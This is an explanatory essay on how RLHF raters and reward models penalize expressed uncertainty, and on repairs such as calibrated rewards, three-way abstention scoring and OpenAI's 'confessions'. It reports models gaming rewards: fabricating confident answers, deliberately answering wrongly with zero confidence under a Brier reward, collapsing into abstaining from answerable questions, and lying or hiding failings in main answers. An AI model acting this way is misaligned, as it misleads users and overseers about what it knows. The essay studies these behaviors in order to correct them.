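The rater can only guess whether the answer is right. Suppose the rater thinks State College is 70% likely to be right. With the values above, the plain answer is worth 0.40, the hedged one 0.38 and the abstention 0. The rater has followed the instruction and still rewarded a fabrication. If the words "I'm not sure" also lower the rater's estimate to 50%, the hedged answer falls to 0.10, and the rater is again penalizing hedging.

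A ranking can correct raters who think any answer is better than none, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to apply it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the ranking to half of the raters and the correct answer to half of each group. If this is right, the ranking should lower the scores of false answers mainly among raters who have the correct answer.

### Does the ranking guide models or raters?

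OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, described a plan to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who produce RLHF data, though the company had not yet used it in that form. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, lists "Express uncertainty" among the Spec's default behaviors, along with assuming good intentions and asking clarifying questions.

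The main text of the October 2025 Model Spec is written as direct instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the primary audience as human, and lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. OpenAI trains models toward the Spec and evaluates them against it, but this does not show that raters now use the ranking to score responses.

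Raters who did use the ranking would need more than its five steps, because OpenAI judges some abstentions much more harshly than others in its own examples. For a difficult math problem, OpenAI marks both a confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" as violations. A model that tries two approaches, admits failure and offers to continue has only "minor issues", as does one that gives a flawed answer and points out the assumption it is unsure about. In these examples, a model gets credit for trying and for saying where the difficulty lies, which the ranking leaves out.

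The examples also discourage needless doubt. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello" (a fixed string of characters that a program computes from the word), the model may give it without hedging, since the hash appears all over the web. OpenAI counts it as a minor issue if the model gives the correct hash but adds "If I remember correctly". The model hasn't memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute the hash.

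OpenAI's advice on wording may be less helpful, because it favors the form of doubt that raters may like least. It tells the model to express doubt by default in conversational language, such as "I'm not sure" or "I think", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. But Gaertig and Simmons found that people marked human advisers down for saying "I'm not sure" and not for giving a probability. Those advisers were predicting uncertain events, so the result may not carry over to questions of fact.

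OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions also places expressing uncertainty one level below truthfulness. Expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", which context alone can override, while only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. A user who seems to want brisk answers could therefore get fewer hedges without asking for them.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the change as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This requirement is broader than the ranking, but by itself it doesn't settle whether a doubtful answer is better than none.

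Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Deciding whether to hedge or abstain is often difficult, so clear examples matter more for candor than for most other behavior.

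Publishing a standard also doesn't make models meet it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In March, OpenAI had given several reasons for such gaps, including that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% may be an example, but it isn't proof, because an answer can be likely enough to be worth giving and still turn out wrong.

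### Truthfulness against helpfulness

The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors remain among the most informative any developer has published. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, contractors were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most tasks. If the stakes were low, however, they were to prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

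Under these instructions, a rater could still prefer the guess in the Pennsylvania example. Naming a city is more helpful than naming none, the stakes are low, and a rater who can't check the answer can't tell how untruthful it is. The question about the customer assistant doesn't discourage this preference either, since it comes close to asking which response the rater likes better. These priorities also applied only to the final evaluations, so they couldn't affect the reward model's training.

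InstructGPT's excessive hedging is still the best hint that instructions can influence raters. If the request to reward epistemic humility caused the hedging, an instruction can more than cancel the penalty for admitting uncertainty. But Ouyang and colleagues had no comparison group without the request.

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each, so annotators did not have to weigh one against the other. But safety meant the absence of dangerous or offensive content, and accuracy had no score of its own. An annotator who suspected that a helpful-sounding answer was false still had to account for that in the helpfulness judgment.

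### Two scores in place of one

Developers could have raters score accuracy separately from helpfulness, as Meta did with safety. A rater could then mark "I don't know" as unhelpful without implying that it was a bad response. The developer would decide how much each score counts, which is better than leaving each rater to weigh them individually.

An abstention makes no claim to check, so Nahar and colleagues did not ask raters to score abstentions for accuracy. If the form leaves accuracy blank, the abstention's total depends entirely on helpfulness, where it scores worst. A developer could instead give every abstention a neutral accuracy score, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

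Giving accuracy more weight than satisfaction wouldn't have helped with the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected. Their participants rated false answers slightly above neutral for accuracy and were more satisfied with them than with abstentions. If one response scores higher on both measures, it ranks first under any weighting.

The result changes if someone with an answer key fills in the accuracy score. Suppose a false answer gets 1 for accuracy and an abstention still gets 3. When abstentions were rare and came with a reason, average satisfaction was 1.91 for an abstention and 2.99 for a false answer. The abstention then scores higher overall once accuracy has a little more than half the weight of satisfaction (1.08 ÷ 2 = 0.54). If the abstention comes without a reason, accuracy needs nearly 0.9 times the weight of satisfaction. Separate scores are therefore useful mainly when different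 people, or at least people with different information, supply them.

The two scores can also influence each other when the same person gives both. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers misjudged factual errors when an answer sounded hesitant, so hesitancy could lower the accuracy score as well as the helpfulness score. A developer who added the two scores would then count the same penalty twice.

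### Answer keys, search tools and rubrics

Giving raters the correct answer is the best-supported design, since EMBER's annotators judged hedged and plain answers almost identically when they had it. But they were judging correctness, and nobody has shown that an answer key has the same effect when raters choose which answer they prefer.

An answer key also shows only whether the model was right, not whether its doubt was reasonable. A model with a 55% chance of being right should say so, but 55% of the time the rater will see an "unnecessary" hedge on a correct answer. Even a well-informed rater who judges one response at a time will therefore mark down some justified doubt. Developers can correct for this by averaging scores over many questions on which the model was about equally sure, as long as raters score each outcome instead of only picking the better response.

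Many questions have no answer key, so developers can let raters search for answers. Permission to search is not enough if the pay encourages speed. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, but the workers still missed most of the errors in assertive responses. When developers do the searching themselves, they should give raters the evidence they find rather than another model's verdict, because people trusted such verdicts too much in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

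Experts can also decide in advance what a good response to a question should contain. HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by 262 physicians. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and each one met adds or subtracts points. One of the test's themes, responding under uncertainty, includes conversations that call for doubt and others in which hedging would be inappropriate.

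In this design, the physicians decide when an answer should hedge, and the person or model scoring it applies their decision. A grader who finds hedging irritating must still award the points if the physicians asked for it. That could reduce the penalty for hedging, whether it comes from an unmet need or an impression of incompetence. But HealthBench measures models and doesn't compare raters' scores with and without a rubric. Its grader is also an automated judge, which may have its own bias against hedging.

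The points need as much care as the criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the correct dose of a medicine, takes away 8 for a wrong dose, and gives 4 for saying that the evidence is limited. A model that is 40% sure of the dose can expect these totals:

- naming the dose without a caveat: 4 − 4.8 = −0.8
- naming the dose with the caveat: −0.8 + 4 = 3.2
- giving only the caveat: 4

The rubric rewards the model for holding back, which is probably what a physician would want at 40%. But the caveat also earns 4 points at 99%, so the model would score highest by including it in every response. To prevent this, the rubric must deduct points for unjustified doubt. The physicians can say when the medical evidence is uncertain, but they don't know which facts the model has learned, so a rubric is better at rewarding doubt about the subject than doubt about the model's recall.

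### Raters who can't judge

All of these designs assume that the rater has a real judgment to record, but Ghafouri and colleagues found many cases where that is doubtful. They compared pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of human ratings on 100-point scales. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs.

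The extreme cases are hard to explain as changes of mind. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating in one wording and zero in another. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content in PRISM and classified 57% as *non-attitudes*, meaning the person had no opinion and gave a rating because the task required one. They made these classifications themselves and examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% figure is weak evidence about ratings in general.

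The data is mostly about harm and general quality, so it can't show how consistently people rate "I don't know". But it does suggest that inconsistent ratings would be hard to fix by choosing raters carefully. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

Removing inconsistent raters after collecting their ratings changes the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings from the more and less consistent halves of the annotators differed by about 13 points. The paper reports this gap as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

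Training is a more promising idea, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test it. In the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, people learned to use hedges well after about 20 rounds of feedback. Raters could practice in the same way on questions with known answers and see how often a confident response is false. The practice responses would have to come from the model the raters will score, since a hedge can be informative in one model and meaningless in another. Even well-trained raters would not know the answers to new questions, and at best would know not to put much trust in a confident tone.

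The simplest remedy is to let raters say they can't judge. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed people's answers dramatically. Some annotation projects have offered similar options. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip items outside their expertise. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 could mark a choice as "negligibly better/unsure", but they still had to choose a response first. That label also doesn't show whether a rater was sure the two responses were equally good or had no idea which was better.

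A rough calculation shows what a separate option could do. Suppose raters compare guesses with abstentions, and half of the guesses are right. Raters can check the guess on 60% of the items, and they choose it half the time on those. They can't check it on the other 40%, where they choose it 80% of the time because it sounds plausible.

| Raters who use the option when they can't check | Comparisons won by the guess | Reward gap in the guess's favor |
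|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.49 |
| Half | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| All | 50% | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the option helps only if raters recognize their own ignorance. A rater who completely believes a false answer will not tick the box, and Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment suggests people often don't notice when software has misled them.

Discarding the skipped items would also be a mistake. Most are obscure questions, where the model most needs to learn to abstain, and a reward model trained only on easy questions would have to extrapolate to predict how raters judge abstentions on difficult ones. Developers would do better to pass these items to someone who knows the answer or has time to find it.

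### Remedies from the workplace

A rater who ticks "I can't judge" is admitting ignorance to the people who pay for judgments, and so can face the same pressure as an employee with bad news to report. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A company that pays only for completed comparisons, or drops raters who skip too many, punishes the candor it needs. Paying the same for "I can't judge" as for a verdict would remove the financial incentive to guess, though some raters would then use the option to avoid work. Developers could catch this by occasionally including items that anyone can judge.

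Much of the workplace research on such incentives is about psychological safety. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups to study what leads to it and what follows from it. They also examined whether it predicts performance and helpful behavior beyond what good relations with leaders and engagement at work explain. The large number of samples makes the estimated associations more precise, but doesn't establish that a manager who makes people feel safer will hear more bad news.

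The two meta-analyses of voice and silence also found that psychological safety is more closely related to silence than to voice. That may be enough for raters, since developers don't need them to volunteer ideas, only to stop inventing judgments they don't have. Reassurance has no obvious counterpart for models. Telling a model that it is safe to admit doubt, while raters continue to mark doubt down, would be like a manager announcing an open-door policy and then giving worse reviews to employees who use it.

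Aviation has gone further by formally promising not to punish. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States report mistakes and hazards in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA itself has no power to punish the people who send reports.

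The system has collected a very large number of reports, so people are evidently willing to use it. But there is no comparable group of pilots without the protection, and flying has become safer for many other reasons, so this isn't a controlled test.

Developers could copy the separation between the person who hears the doubt and the person who sets the reward. A model could output its confidence in a separate field that raters never see, and a program could score that field against the correct answer. Raters then couldn't mark the answer down for admitting doubt. The finished product would still have to show the doubt to users, who need to see it. The method works only where a correct answer is available.

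Formal channels can also make people more selective about what they report. Pilots have the most reason to file when they might need the protection, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. An employee with an official form for safety hazards may decide that a vague worry isn't worth reporting, especially if they already believe that people should have solid data before speaking up.

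Models could become similarly selective about which uncertainties they admit. If a rubric gives points for mentioning outdated information or missing context, training rewards those two admissions and no others. The model may then make them routinely and still state a date it is unsure of as fact. This possible effect has not been measured, but developers can look for it by testing the model on questions that are hard for reasons the rubric doesn't cover.

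## Correcting the reward when ratings are biased

Developers can also correct the reward without changing the ratings. Some methods change the reward model and don't need known correct answers, but they assume that raters chose the better responses. Others bypass the raters and score responses against known correct answers. These have sharply reduced errors in several experiments, but some have also trained models to stop answering altogether.

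### Matching confidence to the reward

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor high stated confidence in both good and bad responses, and they tried two ways to correct this. In the first, they made two versions of each chosen and each rejected response in the preference data, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then trained an existing reward model further to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones.

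This method doesn't need ground-truth answers, but it treats the response the rater chose as the correct one. If a rater picked "State College" over "I don't know", the repaired reward model learns to reward high confidence in "State College". Leng and colleagues used only pairs with a large gap between the two responses' scores, which should remove near-ties but not mistakes that raters made without hesitation.

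The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation during training. A program removes the confidence statement, has the reward model score the rest of the response, and compares that score with a running average of past scores:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a response scores 1 when the average is 2. If the model stated a confidence of 0.9, its reward is 1 + 2 × (−1) × 0.4 = 0.2. If it stated 0.2, its reward is 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−0.3) = 1.6. For a response that scores 3, the reward is 3.8 if the model stated 0.9 and 2.4 if it stated 0.2.

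The formula has two weaknesses. First, the adjustment is linear in confidence, so a model that expects even a slightly above-average score does best by claiming complete certainty. Second, the running average mixes scores from different prompts, but the Bradley–Terry formula fits only differences between responses to the same prompt. A correct answer could therefore earn more by sounding unsure if every response to that question scores low.

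The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy. Accuracy is in parentheses.

| Questions | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 6.8 (91.1%) | 2.7 (89.8%) | 3.2 (90.6%) |
| Common sense | 17.3 (76.4%) | 12.1 (77.1%) | 4.6 (77.0%) |
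| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 42.5 (46.5%) | 39.9 (47.0%) | 34.9 (44.6%) |
| Grade-school math | 88.4 (11.0%) | 83.9 (11.9%) | 80.3 (10.5%) |

Both repairs reduced calibration error on all four sets and changed accuracy by no more than about two points. They helped least on the math questions, where the model was most overconfident. It got about one in ten right, but its stated confidence was still near 100%. Letting the model reason first helped more, and the adjusted reward then cut the error from 25.7 to 15.5 points.

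Although calibration error fell, the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the science questions. A measure of this separation, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with the retrained reward model and to 0.59 with the adjusted reward. Part of the improvement in calibration probably came from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. Both methods also train a number that the model gives on request, so they may have little effect on whether it says "I'm not sure" in ordinary conversation.

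### Removing the hedge from the reward model

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model without retraining it. Just before a reward model gives its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded these for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the same answers without that opening. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then subtracted each new response's component along that direction before the model scored it:

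new activations = h − α(p · h)p

Here h is the original list and α sets the strength of the removal. For example, if the list has two numbers and the first represents hedging, a response at (3, 4) moves to (0, 4) when α is 1. When α is 1.5, it moves to (−1.5, 4), which reverses the hedging signal.

The removal made all five reward models more favorable to hedged wrong answers and better at choosing hedged correct answers. Afterwards, a model still preferred the plain version when it could rank the answers correctly without hedges, and preferred the hedged version when it couldn't. This is close to the ideal order for an unbiased scorer. Average accuracy on the general test RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

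The right strength varies, though. Fein and colleagues also applied the technique in their test with confidence labels. The table shows the correlation between each reward model's highest-scoring label and its accuracy.

| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

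Removing the direction completely doubled the correlation for one model but cut it by more than half for the other two, presumably because their preference for a label already contained useful information. Developers can find the direction from two wordings of the same answer, without knowing the correct answer. They do need questions with known answers to decide how much of it to remove.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected hedging scores, so nobody knows whether doing so would make the model hedge more sensibly. A single direction may also miss subtler forms of doubt. The technique failed to correct reward models' tendency to agree with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

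### Scoring "I don't know" separately

Developers can do without raters when a program can check the answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It used GRPO, which compares each response's score with the average for the model's responses to the same question. If one response abstains and the other fabricates, a reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer scores them the same. The three-way reward puts the abstention half a point above the pair's average and the fabrication half a point below. If another response is correct, the abstention tends to fall below the average, and training discourages it.

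Llama 3.1 8B was trained on questions from CRAG, a factual test, with retrieved documents supplied. With the three-way reward, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Most of the errors it prevented became abstentions. The two-way reward produced about four points more correct answers (60.3%), but it also left 39.5% wrong and almost eliminated abstention.

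Paying for abstention, which might seem the obvious cure for a candor penalty, was less successful:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from 0 to 0.5 prevented 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 6.1 right ones. A developer who considers an error much worse than a missed answer might accept that.

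Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times in a row. On grade-school math, which was not in the training data, this model abstained from 91.3% of questions and answered 2.4% correctly, compared with 83.0% for the untrained model. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained from 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly, so it seems to have better learned when to abstain.

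Mohamadi and colleagues, whose logic-puzzle experiment showed that penalizing errors can teach a model to abstain, also trained a model on difficult math problems. With no penalty, 11.4% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 10, that fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained from 34% of the problems. This kind of reward requires exact checking. Wei and colleagues used language models as judges in their evaluation. If such a judge also supplied the reward and marked down hedged correct answers, it would bring back the bias against hedging.

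### Rewarding an honest number

A three-way reward teaches a model whether to answer, but not how sure to sound. To teach that too, a developer can have the model state a confidence c with each answer and base the reward on both c and whether the answer is right. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasts, subtracts (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the model loses least on average by stating c = p, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its average reward. Leng and colleagues' straight-line adjustment lacks this property.

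Used alone, though, the Brier score does not penalize a model that answers wrongly on purpose and states zero confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with only this reward. The model was well calibrated, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets.

The repair is to add a point for a correct answer, but the size of the confidence penalty matters. Suppose the penalty is k times the Brier score and the model states its confidence honestly. Its expected reward is then

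p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, the expected reward is p², which is never negative and grows with the chance of being right. With k = 2, it is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.12 if it tries honestly, and zero if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports no confidence in it.

Tan and colleagues observed the difference in practice. On the hardest of a set of questions with some source documents removed, a model rewarded only for correctness got 21.0% right, compared with 20.3% under the reward with k = 1 and 9.6% under the one with k = 2. On the easy questions in the same set, k = 2 reduced accuracy by a much smaller proportion (53.0% against 62.7%), so the model seems to have given up mainly where it expected to fail. It abstained on some questions by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, including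 some it could have answered.

### One model for different stakes

A fixed penalty builds one level of caution into a model, but a person asking about medicines needs more caution from it than a person playing a quiz. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

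He and colleagues traced a similar failure in an earlier method to the way GRPO scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the rewards are 0 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 0 and −9 with a penalty of 9. After the division both pairs become 1 and −1, so the model can't learn from them that the second mistake carried nine times the penalty. Most groups in the training run contained only one or two different rewards, so the scaling removed most of the information about the size of the penalty.

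He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for the most demanding targets. Their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when prompted to aim for 10% accuracy among its answers, and on 49% when prompted to aim for 90%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

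This is real control, apparently the first of its kind in a single model, but 81% is still short of the 90% requested. Even when a user asks for caution, the model still has to detect which facts it is likely to get wrong, and the shortfall was worst on obscure ones. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests such facts, even the larger 30-billion-parameter model missed its accuracy targets by an average of 37 percentage points.

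### When training teaches a model never to answer

Penalties for errors can also make a model abstain too much. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining from everything. Another model, trained with a penalty of 10, abstained from 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, though abstention fell to about 10% by step 300. If a developer had stopped training around step 80, the model would have been nearly useless.

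Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even to a model that knows many of the answers. Suppose half of the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of success, half are hard, with a 5% chance, and an error loses 4 points. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which earns about 0.38 points per question. But answering everything loses 1.5 points per question, so a model that starts out that way can quickly improve its score by answering fewer questions of both kinds. If the same internal settings control how willing it is to answer easy and hard questions, learning to skip the hard ones also makes it skip more of the easy ones.

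In the case Che and colleagues analyze, the penalty for drifting from the starting model does not bring the model back once it has almost stopped answering. The penalty and the reward both push on the model in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that it answers. This factor is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at P = 0.001, so by then neither has much effect. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

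The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a training mix chosen so that answering every question would lose points. When forced to answer, the model got one set of questions right at least 94% of the time. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering those questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted roughly 6,000 steps before the model recovered.

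TruthRL avoided this outcome, and Che and colleagues suggest that its low penalty and its training data may explain why. The results with retrieved documents fit that explanation. A model fine-tuned to answer every question got slightly more than half of the CRAG questions right, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its average reward is slightly positive.

Their own remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, rewarding correct answers and scoring the reported confidence with a Brier score. The model withholds answers only after training, when its reported confidence is too low. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the test questions, with 94% accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that the model would express the same confidence in words.

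Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also got better results by separating the answer from the decision to show it. They first penalized Qwen3-14B for errors in twelve training runs, but none of the method variations they compared produced a consistent gain. They then trained a separate selector to judge whether the original model's answers were correct. On one set of trivia questions, the system showed more of its answers with the selector than with a simpler confidence filter (30.9% versus 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% versus 23.0%). On a second set, which the selector had not been trained on, 43% of the answers shown were wrong, and the system would have scored higher by showing none.

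### Questions without an answer key

Even for trivia, checking responses against "true answers" can produce errors. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that the automatic check had marked wrong. They did not pick the responses at random, so 40 in 150 is not the check's error rate, but a model trained on such a check loses points for correct answers in unexpected wording.

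Open-ended requests are much harder, because a reply to someone deciding whether to change careers may contain a dozen claims, some factual and some matters of judgment, and has no single chance of being right. A developer could check each claim separately, but a model could then keep its score high by making fewer claims or vaguer ones, and reward models already tend to overrate vague claims. The repairs by Leng and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues can still be used on such replies, because neither needs a reference answer for each reply. But a calibrated reward model still depends on the raters' choices, and removing a bias against hedging doesn't teach it which claims should be hedged.

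In its 2025 work on "confessions," OpenAI tried to reward honesty without first judging how good the answer was. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. Admitting a fault therefore isn't held against the answer, much as pilots get immunity for reporting their own mistakes. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and found that it often confessed when it had lied or left out a failing in its main answer, and that training made its reports modestly more honest.

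The method needs a judge that can recognize an honest report, and it works only if an honest report is easier for the model to produce than a convincing false one. If the model has wrongly learned that State College was the capital, even an honest report won't reveal the error. The main answer is also rewarded as before, so if raters prefer a confident guess, the model still learns to give one.
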